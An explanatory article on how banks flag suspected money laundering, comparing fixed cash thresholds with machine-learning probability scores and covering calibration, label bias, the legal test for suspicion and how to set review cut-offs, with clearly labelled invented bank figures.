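# From Fixed Thresholds to Probability Scores in Anti-Money-Laundering Compliance

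## How rules and model scores flag suspicious customers

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income. Most countries require banks to watch for money laundering and terrorist financing, and to report what they suspect. Staff cannot read every payment, so banks use transaction monitoring, an automated search of customers' payments and behaviour for signs of either crime. Traditionally, this search has used business rules, which are if-then conditions with a fixed limit, called a threshold. For example, a rule might raise an alert for every cash deposit above €10,000. Many banks now also use machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past cases and score each customer or alert by how likely it is to deserve investigation.

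Rules and models both only pick out customers for a person to review. Whether the bank then reports a customer depends on that review and on a legal test that does not specify a numerical probability.

### From payment to report

The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper drawn from banks' own experience, sets out the usual path. Monitoring takes place after the payment has gone through. The system raises an alert, and an analyst checks whether the customer's behaviour has a plausible explanation. If the analyst cannot reasonably exclude laundering or terrorist financing, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the national financial intelligence unit. That unit adds information of its own and passes what it finds suspicious to law enforcement. (Dutch banks will file "unusual activity reports" until July 2027, when EU law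 switches them to SARs. The monitoring methods are the same.)

American practice has a few more stages. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which publishes the manual US bank examiners use, describes them in *Suspicious Activity Reporting*. Alerts come from software, branch staff and police inquiries. An investigator reviews account records, the bank's file on the customer and media searches, then writes up a conclusion. Typically, a separate person or committee decides whether to file a report, and the bank records the reason either way. The FFIEC calls this decision "an inherently subjective judgment".

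The legal test stands in a federal regulation, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any one of the following:

- the money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction serves to hide such money or to avoid a reporting requirement;
- someone designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering statute;
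- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

"Has reason to suspect" is the broadest standard. A bank can meet it even if nobody there suspected anything, as long as the facts it had gave grounds for suspicion. The bank does not have to prove the underlying crime, or even identify it.

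Software can detect that a payment is out of character, but it takes a review to establish that there is no known reasonable explanation, such as an inheritance or a house sale. The law therefore distinguishes an alert from a suspicion. A bank has 30 days from "initial detection" to file a suspicious activity report, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. Under FFIEC guidance, this period begins when a reviewer concludes that the activity is suspicious, not when a system flags the transaction. From then on, the bank must also keep the report secret from the customer.

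### One rule: cash above €10,000

The cash-deposit rule has several merits. An analyst who opens an alert knows at once what triggered it. An auditor can rerun the rule on last year's deposits, get the same list, and check any entry by hand. The rule is also clearly connected to a known risk, since many crimes generate cash that has to enter the banking system somewhere.

A fixed cash threshold is weak because it measures only how much cash a customer deposits. It flags a restaurant that banks a holiday weekend's takings and a pensioner who has sold a car, but misses a customer who deposits €9,500 on four separate days. Splitting cash this way is called structuring. In a very similar case, FFIEC warns banks that a filter that responds only to daily cash above $10,000 will miss deposits that customers keep slightly below the reporting amount.

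The usual fix is to add more rules. FFIEC gives examples, such as a filter for cash between $7,000 and $10,000, or one for repeated $3,000 transactions that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. These rules catch more structuring, but each adds limits that a customer can guess and stay under, and each flags more people with honest reasons to handle cash. Large banks' systems can combine overlapping conditions with separate criteria for different groups of customers, so one crude rule is not a fair measure of a whole system, but every rule in it still has these weaknesses.

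Base rate, precision and recall quantify this problem. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, of whom 200 are investigation-worthy, meaning that a full review would escalate or report them. The base rate is the share of all customers who are investigation-worthy, here 0.2%. Suppose also that the cash rule raises alerts on 1,000 customers, 50 of whom are investigation-worthy. Precision is the share of alerts that are investigation-worthy, here 5%. Recall is the share of all investigation-worthy customers that the system alerts on, here 25%.

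A real bank can calculate its precision from finished reviews, but not its recall, because it has not reviewed the 99,000 customers without an alert and so does not know the figure of 200. Lowering the limit to €5,000 would raise recall and usually reduce precision further.

Rule-based monitoring normally has low precision, according to the Dutch Banking Association. Pressure from supervisors may be part of the cause. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, argues in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* that banks keep extending their coverage to satisfy supervisors, even where their own data show that the extra monitoring leads to almost no escalations. Banks have an obvious interest in making this complaint, but it fits their incentives, because a bank can expect criticism for dropping a rule but rarely for keeping one that wastes its analysts'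 time.

### How a model arrives at a score

A model starts from features, which are measured inputs such as total cash deposits over three months. Others might be the number of cash deposits per week, transfers to high-risk countries, or the bank's existing risk rating of the customer. Some features suggest innocence, such as regular payments to government agencies or a long, stable history.

A supervised model also needs labels, the recorded outcomes that it learns to predict, such as whether an analyst escalated the case or whether the bank filed a SAR. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A sum of −3 gives a score of about 0.05, and a sum of 0 gives 0.5. Training finds the weights that best separate past customers with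 a positive label from the rest. The bank then applies the same weights to customers whose outcome it does not yet know.

A decision tree sorts customers by a series of conditions, such as cash above one amount and then transfers abroad above another. Methods such as random forests and gradient boosting combine many trees into one score. The conditions closely resemble business rules, but the algorithm picks the limits from data, and no single limit determines the score. These models can also account for combinations of behavior. For example, a customer who makes deposits that look like structuring and then sends money to a high-risk country may be of more concern than two customers who each do one of these things.

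The models' weak point is the labels they are trained on. The Dutch Banking Association says that monitoring has no gold standard for labels, and that they do not necessarily become more accurate as banks move from using escalations to SARs to closed accounts. A SAR label records a bank's decision, not a crime, and FFIEC calls the judgement behind that decision subjective. Labels also come largely from customers whom the old rules flagged, so a launderer who never triggered a rule appears in the training data as an ordinary customer, and a model trained on that data will partly reproduce the old system's gaps. The Wolfsberg Group recommends adding cases from other sources, including those that staff raised by hand and those that began with a law-enforcement order. This should help, but the data will still lack cases that nobody noticed.

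Unsupervised models work without labels. Clustering groups customers with similar behaviour. Anomaly detection measures how far a customer departs from a reference group, so the result depends heavily on which group the bank chooses. FFIEC gives the example of a cheque-cashing business, which would normally withdraw currency to pay its customers, so large currency deposits are unusual. If the business has always made such deposits, the bank will find the anomaly by comparing it with other cheque cashers rather than with its own past.

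Unsupervised models are suited to detecting laundering methods for which a bank has no past examples. They produce more false alerts than supervised models because unusual behaviour is often innocent. An anomaly score measures how unusual a customer's behaviour is, so the bank does not know how many high-scoring customers warrant suspicion until analysts have investigated some of them. If a bank has a few labelled cases and a lot of unlabelled data, it can use semi-supervised methods, which draw on both.

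Banks also have to choose how many risks one model should cover. A general model uses features for many risks and can find combinations across them, but it is hard to tell how well it covers any particular risk. The alternative is a set of focus models, each covering one risk, such as cash structuring or high-risk countries. These are easier to adjust and repair individually, and an analyst can see which risk triggered an alert. However, they are poor at detecting interactions between risks, and a bank with many risks may have to maintain many models.

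### Closing alerts and raising them

Banks use models in two ways. The more cautious is triage, also called noise reduction. Rules still raise the alerts, and a supervised model scores each one by how likely it is to be a true hit. The system automatically closes alerts that score below a chosen cut-off.

Suppose the invented bank's triage model closes 600 of its 1,000 cash alerts, including two that were investigation-worthy. Analysts now review 400 alerts and find 48 cases, so precision rises from 5% to 12% and recall falls from 25% to 24%. Analysts have much less to review and miss only two more cases, but triage can never raise recall above what the rules achieved, because the model scores only the alerts they generate. The Dutch Banking Association stresses that analysts still take a meaningful part in every decision to file a SAR, but no analyst reads the alerts that the triage model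 closes, so the decision not to investigate those alerts moves from analysts to the model.

In the other use, the model raises the alerts. It scores every customer in its scope, and those at or above the cut-off go to an analyst even if no rule would have flagged them. The rules therefore no longer limit recall, but an alert may not have begun with a visible event.

A score can sort alerts into more than two groups. *Models in alert and event generation*, the Dutch Banking Association's guidance for member banks, describes a scheme with three bands, in which low-risk alerts close automatically, medium-risk alerts get a lighter manual review and high-risk alerts get a comprehensive review. Someone has to choose the two cut-offs that separate the bands.

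### The judgement inside a fixed limit

The €10,000 rule rests on a judgement about likelihood, as a score does. Whether a deposit exceeded €10,000 is a fact, but whoever set the limit also judged that such a deposit was likely enough to be suspicious to deserve an analyst's time, and probably never wrote that down as a likelihood. At the invented bank, analysts review twenty deposits under the rule for every one that merits investigation. Whoever chose the limit in effect accepted that ratio, and also accepted that a deposit of €9,999 did not merit review. The 5% is an average over all deposits from €10,001 to half a million, and the rule does not distinguish between them.

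In its guidance for US examiners, the FFIEC expects a bank's management to document its thresholds, be able to explain why they suit the bank's risks, and test them periodically. The Dutch Banking Association goes further by counting business rules as models under a definition the Federal Reserve published in 2011, so the same conditions apply to a cash rule and a neural network.

Using a score still requires judgement, because a customer at 0.07 is neither suspicious nor clear until someone sets a cut-off. The score is also only as reliable as its calibration, meaning how well scores agree with observed frequencies. Under a rule, a bank has to defend only the limit and show that the deposit exceeded it, but with a score it has to defend the features, the labels, the cut-off and the cases it has agreed to miss. This is more work, including some that everyone could skip under a rule.

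Some rules should stay because the law sets the amount. Under eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, US financial institutions other than casinos must, with some exceptions, report every cash transaction of more than $10,000, whether or not it seems suspicious. A bank would still have to report a $12,000 cash deposit even if its model scored it at almost zero.

The government set the $10,000 threshold in 1970, and the reasons for choosing it no longer hold. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants less reporting, points out in a comment letter that $10,000 would have bought two Corvettes at the time, and that nobody has produced data to show it is the right figure. In July 2026 members of Congress from both parties urged the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, to raise it, as Roland reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed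 by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). By September the Treasury was working on increases that would take account of how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The rule would then have a second input, but anyone could still check it from the deposit amount and how long the customer has been with the bank.

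### How far banks had moved by 2026

Most UK financial firms surveyed report using AI, but these figures cover more than monitoring. *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (techUK, 2024) reports that 58% of firms used AI in 2022 and 75% in 2024. The next survey in the series, published in October 2026, put the share at 86%, according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026). Only about 100 firms completed that survey in full, and they reported on themselves, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

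Any use of AI counts towards these totals. In a global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the most common internal uses were process automation (79% of respondents, at pilot stage or beyond), data visualisation and software engineering (75% each). A firm could therefore be in the 86% without using any model for transaction monitoring. The European Banking Authority's *Special topic* reports, from spring 2024 data, that most EU banks used AI methods such as regression, but counting regression as AI makes that threshold easy to meet. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) suggests some interest in this particular use, as UK firms named anti-money-laundering and fraud work among the areas where AI already helped them most.

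The evidence on replacing rules specifically is thinner and suggests a slower change. El Harras and Salahddine (2025), in *Tracking financial crime through code and law*, repeat an earlier finding by Oztas and colleagues that the shift is "more of an aspiration than a current reality". Their review covers studies only up to 2024, so it may understate how far banks have moved. The Dutch Banking Association writes that banks "currently strive for a transition", and that a common way to begin is to add a triage model to the existing rules. The Wolfsberg Group describes machine learning as a booster for a rules-based system or, "in some cases", the primary detector. In 2026, rules probably still raise most alerts at most banks, and where banks use a model, it probably sorts those alerts more often than it replaces the rules.

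## Reading a score as evidence about a case

An analyst can immediately check whether a deposit exceeded the cash rule's €10,000 threshold, but can't check a score of 0.12 the same way, because it is an estimate that has to be revised as facts come in. Bayes' rule describes how to revise it, and also how much evidence an alert provides before anyone has looked at the customer.

### How much an alert is worth

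Bayes' rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears among customers worth investigating, divided by how often it appears among everyone else. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the customer is worth investigating, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

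A second invented bank, larger than the first, has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are worth investigating. All the figures in the table are fictitious.

| | Rules | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Investigation-worthy customers among them | 400 | 600 |
| Other customers among them | 19,600 | 4,400 |
| Precision | 2% | 12% |
| Recall | 40% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alert | 20 | 136 |

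Before any alert, the odds that a customer is worth investigating are 1 to 999. The model flags 60% of customers worth investigating and 0.44% of the others, so its alert has a likelihood ratio of 136. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of 3 to 22, or a probability of 12%. An alert from the rules has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the initial odds to 1 to 49, or a probability of 2%.

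As evidence, the model's alert is nearly seven times as strong, yet 88% of the customers it flags are not investigation-worthy. Customers who are not investigation-worthy outnumber those who are by so much that even a very small error rate produces thousands of false alerts. For half of its alerts to be right at the same recall, the model could flag only 600 of the 999,000 customers who are not investigation-worthy.

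A high enough cut-off can make most alerts correct, but the model then misses more laundering. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, tested a model on 1.4 million synthetic transactions, 1,697 of them laundering. At a strict cut-off, 64 of the model's 72 alerts were correct, but it missed the other 1,633 laundering transactions. Simple rules caught 525 but raised about 152,000 alerts. The right cut-off depends on how much harm the missed cases cause.

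The lack of an alert is also weak evidence. At the invented bank, a customer the model has not flagged still has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being worth investigating, down from 1 in 1,000 before scoring.

Dutch reporting data allow a rough real-world version of this sum. Dutch institutions must report some transactions because they exceed a fixed limit, such as a credit-card payment above €15,000, and others because someone suspects a crime. According to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026), fixed limits accounted for 60% of the more than 3 million reports in 2025, but only 13% of the transactions that the unit found suspicious through its own investigations. A transaction reported on suspicion was therefore about ten times as likely to be found suspicious in this way as one reported because of a fixed limit. Part of this difference may arise because reports based on suspicion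 include written reasons, which give the unit's analysts more information.

### Adding what the review finds

Suppose an analyst opens one of the invented model's 5,000 alerts and finds that the money left within a day for newly opened accounts. This pattern appears in 40% of the alerts that prove to merit investigation and in 4% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds that this alert merits investigation therefore rise from 3:22 to 30:22, a probability of 58%. In counts, 240 of the 600 alerts that merit investigation show the pattern, as do 176 of the other 4,400, and 240 out of 416 is also 58%.

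Suppose the analyst instead finds papers for a house sale that match the deposit. If such papers turn up in 2% of true cases and 30% of false ones, the ratio is 1/15 and the probability falls to 0.9%.

The starting probability matters as much as the new fact. For an alert generated by the rules, the same fast onward transfers would raise the probability from 2% to only 17%. If the bank has a calibrated score for the customer, the analyst should start from that score, not the 12% average for all alerts, and should not apply the base rate again because the score already includes it.

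An analyst can also easily count one fact twice. An account that empties within a day will usually have a low closing balance, so the second observation adds almost nothing to the first. An analyst who gives each a ratio of 10 will arrive at 93%, when the probability should stay close to 58%. The same error occurs when the analyst treats large cash deposits as new evidence even though the model has already used them. The ratios above avoid this because they are based on how often a fact appears among customers the model has already flagged.

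In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) tested what happens when software multiplies evidence carelessly. Saka, who works for a legal-technology company, used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, so the results bear on the arithmetic, not on laundering. Two language models scored each fact in 200 cases, and a program combined the scores, partly by Bayes' rule. The average gap between stated probability and observed frequency rose from 0.16 to 0.46 for one model and from 0.21 to 0.46 for the other. Saka attributes this to a mismatched base rate. The program assumed violations in 90% of cases, as in the training data, but only half of the sample had one. In a separate test on 1,000 cases, a method that discounted overlapping facts gave more accurate probabilities than plain multiplication.

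A bank can estimate its own likelihood ratios by counting how often a fact appears in reviews that led to escalation and in those that did not. These ratios will be somewhat circular, since analysts may have escalated the cases because of that fact.

### Whether 0.10 means one in ten

All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated. Calibration is separate from ranking, because halving every calibrated score would leave customers in the same order but make the probabilities wrong.

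To check calibration, a bank takes cases that the model did not learn from, groups them by score and compares each group's average score with the share that proved investigation-worthy. If 500 customers average 0.15 and 50 of them prove investigation-worthy, the observed share is 0.10 and the gap is 0.05. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Two numbers summarise the result:

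- Expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its number of cases.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 or 0. It reflects ranking as well as calibration.

Both can look excellent even when the scores that produce alerts are wrong. At the invented bank, only 0.5% of customers have a model alert, so if all their scores were 0.40 too high, the calibration error across all customers would rise by just 0.002. The bank should therefore check scores around and above the cut-off separately. It also needs enough cases there, because among 100 customers who each have a 10% chance of warranting investigation, anywhere from about 4 to 16 may do so by luck alone.

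Raw scores are often poorly calibrated because models are trained to separate cases, and some methods do this by pushing scores towards the extremes. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared two methods on five public datasets, none of them about money laundering. The average calibration error was 0.023 for random forests and 0.082 for gradient boosting. Adding trees improved the calibration of random forests, but more rounds of training made gradient boosting's calibration worse.

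Rebalancing the training data distorts scores more. Investigation-worthy cases are so rare that developers often train on equal numbers of investigation-worthy and other cases. Suppose the invented bank keeps all 1,000 investigation-worthy customers and a random 1,000 of the others. This multiplies the odds that a customer in the training data is investigation-worthy by 999. A customer with a true chance of 12% now scores 0.993, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true chance of 0.1%, the same as for a customer picked at random.

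A test on synthetic payments shows the effect. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, which learns from how payments connect accounts. In training, they gave each illicit transaction about 1,070 times the weight of a lawful one. Only 31.5% of the test transactions that scored 0.9974 or more were illicit. Dividing the odds implied by a score of 0.9974 by 1,070 and converting back gives a probability of 26%, which is far closer to the observed 31.5% than the raw score is.

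This division works when developers drop lawful cases at random or reweight them. It does not work for SMOTE, a common method that creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones, because SMOTE also changes what the rare cases look like. Developers can instead recalibrate by fitting a curve from raw scores to observed frequencies on data with the natural mix of cases. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression allows any shape that never falls. In Liu's tests, Platt scaling cut the error of models trained with SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021 and barely affected how they ranked cases.

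It is less clear how far recalibration can be trusted. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of SMOTE, cites simulations in which recalibration did not always repair the damage. Liu's results for undersampling (dropping common cases) are also hard to interpret. On a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395, which Liu attributes mainly to having only about 50 training cases left. But the comparison sample was balanced as well as small, so the test cannot separate the effect of balancing from that of sample size.

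It is safer to train on the natural mix where possible and move the cut-off instead. According to the review, this produces the same shift between precision and recall and leaves the probabilities intact. Few developers would notice if they got this wrong, since none of the 71 empirical studies in the review reports a calibration measure.

Calling a score "calibrated" does not guarantee that it can be read as a probability. Nahimana and Gaba use the word for a cut-off tuned to give about 90% precision, and their proposed scheme fast-tracks scores of 0.95 and above towards a reporting decision. They call the limits illustrative, but a reader could easily take 0.95 to mean a 95% probability. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) describes a better procedure, which is to fit the calibration on data from one period and check it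 on data from a later one.

### What the score predicts

Even a perfectly calibrated score is only the probability that a customer gets the label. If the label is "the bank filed a SAR", a score of 0.9 means that the bank reported about nine in ten similar customers. To convert this into a probability of laundering, one would need to know what share of reported customers launder money and what share of unreported customers do. No bank has these figures, but if they were, hypothetically, 50% and 5%, a score of 0.9 would mean a 45.5% chance of laundering (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05).

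Courts could in principle supply confirmed labels, but *AMLgentex* (2025), which presents a laundering simulator, notes that news of a conviction rarely reaches the bank promptly, if at all. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) describes the labels used at Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer. Its laundering label covers 148 claims that the insurer both refused and reported. According to public court records, none had led to a prosecution for money laundering. The same label applies to a case that rested on a car whose electronics matched a vehicle reported stolen abroad and to one that rested on a customer's finances, in which the investigator had not thought it necessary to ask for bank statements.

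The labels still have some use. The best model placed almost two-thirds of the reported claims among the 2–6% it ranked highest, so it clearly learnt something about which claims investigators find suspicious. But the data cannot show whether those claims involved laundering.

The label also varies with who wrote the report and when. Dutch state auditors graded 647 bank reports from 2023 for the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend*, using a six-point scale for criteria such as whether the bank had explained its suspicion. Average grades at five larger banks ranged from 2.7 to 4.9. Some banks filed in bursts, often on a single day, and at one large bank quality dropped sharply during a burst because staff used stock text. The auditors suspect that deadlines agreed with the supervisor caused some of these bursts. A model would treat reports from a burst as equal in quality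 to any others.

A model trained on analysts' decisions would also learn whom they tend to report. The auditors found that banks report people with foreign-sounding surnames disproportionately often. Sanctions law and official lists of high-risk countries explain part of this, but perhaps not all, and the auditors did not examine the banks' own criteria. If bias accounts for the rest, the model could reproduce it and still pass every calibration check, because those checks compare its scores with the same analysts' decisions.

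A change in the law can also change the label. According to the English summary from the Netherlands Court of Audit (2026), Dutch banks currently have to report on weaker grounds than banks elsewhere in Europe, and EU rules will end this difference in 2027. A Dutch model trained on older reports will then predict decisions under a test that no longer applies.

Customers whom nobody reviewed have no real label. Developers usually count them as negatives, so the model learns the product of two chances:

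chance of a positive label = chance of a review × chance that a review leads to a report

Suppose a review would lead to a report for 30% of customers with some unusual pattern, but the old rules sent only one in ten of them to an analyst. A model trained with the unreviewed customers labelled as negatives will learn to score the group at 0.03, so the bank may continue to overlook them. Training only on reviewed alerts avoids these false negatives, but the scores then hold only for customers who resemble past alerts. The bank can address this by also reviewing some customers whom the system would not have flagged.

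The gap can be large. At Fremtind, handlers settle 99.9% of claims without an investigation, and the study treats those claims as legitimate. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) tests a laundering detector on simulated payments and leaves most of the simulated crime unconfirmed. Only 14.5% of criminal payments received a confirmed label, and evasive schemes received one about half as often as standard ones. The 14.5% is a design choice, not a measurement from any bank, but the pattern is plausible. A model trained on such labels has the fewest confirmed examples of the launderers who hide best.

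### Whether a probability can amount to suspicion

A bank must report when it suspects money laundering, so it matters whether a score can satisfy the legal test for suspicion. In England, the main authority is the Court of Appeal's *R v Da Silva* (2006). Hilda Da Silva's husband managed coffee bars, and the wages of non-existent employees went into her bank accounts. The trial judge told the jury that any "inkling or fleeting thought" that the money was criminal would count as suspicion. The Court of Appeal upheld her conviction but corrected the definition. A defendant suspects something if he or she thinks there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that it is true. Vague unease is not enough, but the suspicion need not be clear, rest on reasonable grounds or be "targeted on specific facts".

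The case concerned a crime under a 1988 statute, not a bank's duty to report. The Law Gazette's *Money laundering* says that the same considerations apply under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, which now governs reporting. That Act also has an objective test, under which a person can be liable for failing to report when there were reasonable grounds for suspicion.

The judgment gives no percentage, but "more than fanciful" is a low standard. A 12% chance of crime would seem to meet it, and perhaps a 2% chance would too. On this reading, the invented bank would have to report all 5,000 customers its model flagged, even before anyone had looked at them.

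There are good reasons to resist that conclusion. The score gives the probability that a case is worth investigating, not the probability of crime. The test also concerns what a person thinks, so a software output of 0.12 is not itself a suspicion. An analyst who reads the score might form one, but the court allowed that someone may entertain a suspicion and then honestly dismiss it after further thought, as an analyst does after finding the papers for the house sale. American law reaches a similar result when the ground for reporting is unusual activity, because the bank must first examine the available facts for a reasonable explanation.

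It is harder to say whether a high score would be enough if the review found nothing either way. Legal scholars have long argued about purely statistical evidence of this kind. In an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid, so any given spectator is 50.1% likely to have gatecrashed. That probability nominally meets the standard of proof for a civil claim, yet hardly anyone thinks the organisers should win against a spectator picked at random.

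Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the missing element is individualised evidence, which is causally connected to what this particular person did. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that the count of tickets would have been the same if this spectator had paid, so it does not track the truth about him. Frederick Schauer disagrees, holding that all evidence rests on generalisations. We believe an eyewitness because such witnesses are usually right, and that is also a statistic, even if nobody has calculated it. Jonathan Koehler and Daniel Shaviro argued in 1990 that courts that avoid openly statistical evidence will get more verdicts wrong.

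A model score falls somewhere between a bare statistic, like the ticket count, and evidence about the individual, like the eyewitness's account. If the score is high because money passed through the account within hours, it reflects the customer's own conduct, and an innocent customer would probably have behaved differently. If it is high because of the customer's age or district, it would be just as high for an innocent person of the same age or from the same district. The objection to bare statistics is therefore much stronger against some scores than others, and a bank cannot tell how strongly it applies to a given score without knowing what raised that score.

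The scholars' arguments also mostly concern verdicts, which require much stronger evidence than suspicion. Suspicion, in Lord Devlin's words quoted in *Da Silva*, "arises at or near the starting point of an investigation". The English subjective test does not even require suspicion to rest on specific facts, the requirement that would most clearly rule out relying on a score alone. A score alone is therefore ample reason to open a review, and an analyst who has looked for an innocent explanation and found none could probably form a lawful suspicion based partly on the score. A report that cites only the score would be much harder to defend and would give the police little to investigate.

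### Stating the uncertainty of a single case

A score of 0.12 does not show how much to trust the model on this customer. One response is conformal prediction, which replaces the single score with a set of labels that the evidence does not rule out. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, trace the method to work by Gammerman, Vovk and their team in the 1990s.

The method needs cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on. Suppose a bank has 99 known illicit cases and wants 90% coverage. It ranks them from highest score to lowest and uses the 90th score, say 0.30, as a cutoff. Any new case that scores 0.30 or more has "illicit" in its set of possible labels. If the new case is illicit and comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top 90 is 90%. The bank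 sets a cutoff for lawful cases in the same way, counting up from the lowest score. A new case may get one label, both or neither. If it gets both, the score does not distinguish between them.

Shahbazi and colleagues applied this to 1.24 million synthetic test transactions, of which 2,094 were illicit. At a 90% target, the sets contained the right label for 95.1% of illicit transactions and 88.8% of lawful ones. They describe the cases marked only "illicit" as confident. But the method marked 14.6% of all transactions this way, about 180,000, of which at most 1,992 were illicit. That is roughly 1 in 90. (The published figures do not quite agree with each other, and the coverage of lawful transactions implies about 1 in 70.)

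Bayes' rule explains the disappointment. The 90% guarantee means that an illicit transaction will probably get the label "illicit", but an analyst wants to know how likely a transaction with that label is to be illicit. When illicit transactions are this rare, that probability can be around 1% even though 95% of illicit transactions get the label.

The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the old ones, which is doubtful when customers and launderers change their habits. With a 99% target, the same model's coverage was only 97.7% for illicit transactions and 97.8% for lawful ones. The test transactions came from a later period than the calibration data, and the illicit share had risen from 0.10% to 0.17%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the method to networks that change over time. In its laundering case study, also on synthetic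 data, ordinary accounts that deal with malicious ones were prone to false flags. The paper suggests using the sets to pick out such low-confidence cases.

Sorting cases this way is the more promising use. Saka's program decided a case automatically only when one label remained and sent the rest to a person. After tuning, it sent 96.3% of the cases it would have got wrong to human review, up from 72.1% before. Its automatic decisions were right 96.8% of the time, but always guessing "violation" would have been right in 90% of those cases. In monitoring, where 99.9% of customers may be innocent, automatic clearance could be 99.9% accurate and still clear every launderer.

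A bank that adopted the method would also have to calibrate it on its own past decisions, because it has no list of known launderers. The 90% guarantee would then apply to customers its analysts would have reported, but not to launderers they would have cleared.

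## Setting the cut-off and estimating what it misses

Even with calibrated scores, a bank has to decide how high a score must be before an analyst reviews the customer, and any cut-off will miss some customers worth investigating. It helps to decide in a fixed order. The bank states how many misses it will tolerate, estimates what reviews and misses cost, checks whether it has enough analysts, sets the cut-off, records its reasons and names the person who approved it. If it starts with the number of analysts, it tends to use the other steps to justify a figure it has already chosen.

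### How many misses to tolerate

According to the Dutch Banking Association, a bank that uses a model needs a stated risk appetite for missed cases, meaning how much suspicious behaviour it is prepared to leave undetected. That amount cannot be zero, because no bank can detect every illicit transaction, as FFIEC's manual for US examiners acknowledges in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, AMLA (2026), consulted until September on draft guidelines for ongoing monitoring. PayTechLaw's *AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships* reports that, under the draft, a bank's business-wide risk assessment determines how intensively it monitors.

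The hypothetical bank with a million customers has 1,000 worth investigating, and its model finds 600 of them. It is uncomfortable to state in a policy that the bank accepts missing four in ten, but the old rules missed six in ten, and nobody had to approve that. A new system may also miss some cases that the old one caught. The Wolfsberg Group's *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* says this may amount to a change in risk appetite, which the bank should be ready to explain to its supervisors.

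Where a bank has enough good labels, the Dutch Banking Association suggests a numerical target, such as 95% recall. The bank then has to specify which cases the 95% refers to, because during development it can measure recall only against known cases, which are mostly SARs that began with the old rules. A model could find 95% of those and still find only 60% of all customers who warrant investigation. Recall also gives every missed case equal weight, so the association wants banks to also assess how serious the missed cases are.

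### Weighing a review against a miss

Let *p* be a customer's calibrated score, *R* the cost of a review and *M* the cost the bank assigns to missing an investigation-worthy case. If an analyst reviews the customer, the bank pays *R* whatever the outcome. If nobody does, the bank pays *M* with probability *p*, an expected cost of *p* × *M*. A review is therefore worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than *R*, or:

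*p* > *R*/*M*

If a review costs €50 and a miss costs €2,500, the cut-off is 50/2,500, or 2%. Ignoring a customer who scores 12% would cost €300 on average, far more than the review, while ignoring one who scores 1% would cost €25, half as much as the review.

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every case worth pursuing that they review. If they recognise only 80% of them, reviews prevent less on average and the cut-off rises to 2.5%. *R* should also include the burden on innocent customers who have to answer questions, which is easy to leave out because it does not appear in the compliance budget.

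The rule applies to each customer's own score, not to average precision. On average, the invented model's alerts have a 12% chance of being worth investigating, but a customer just above the cut-off has only a 2% chance. A manager should therefore look at the lowest-scoring alerts to judge whether the cut-off is too low.

Suppose that 2% is the cut-off that produced the invented bank's 5,000 alerts. With *R* fixed at €50, the choice of *M* makes a large difference:

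| Cost assigned to a miss | Cut-off | Alerts | Cases found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2,500 | 2% | 5,000 | 600 | 12% | 60% |
| €5,000 | 1% | 15,000 | 750 | 5% | 75% |
| €50,000 | 0.1% | 75,000 | 930 | 1.2% | 93% |

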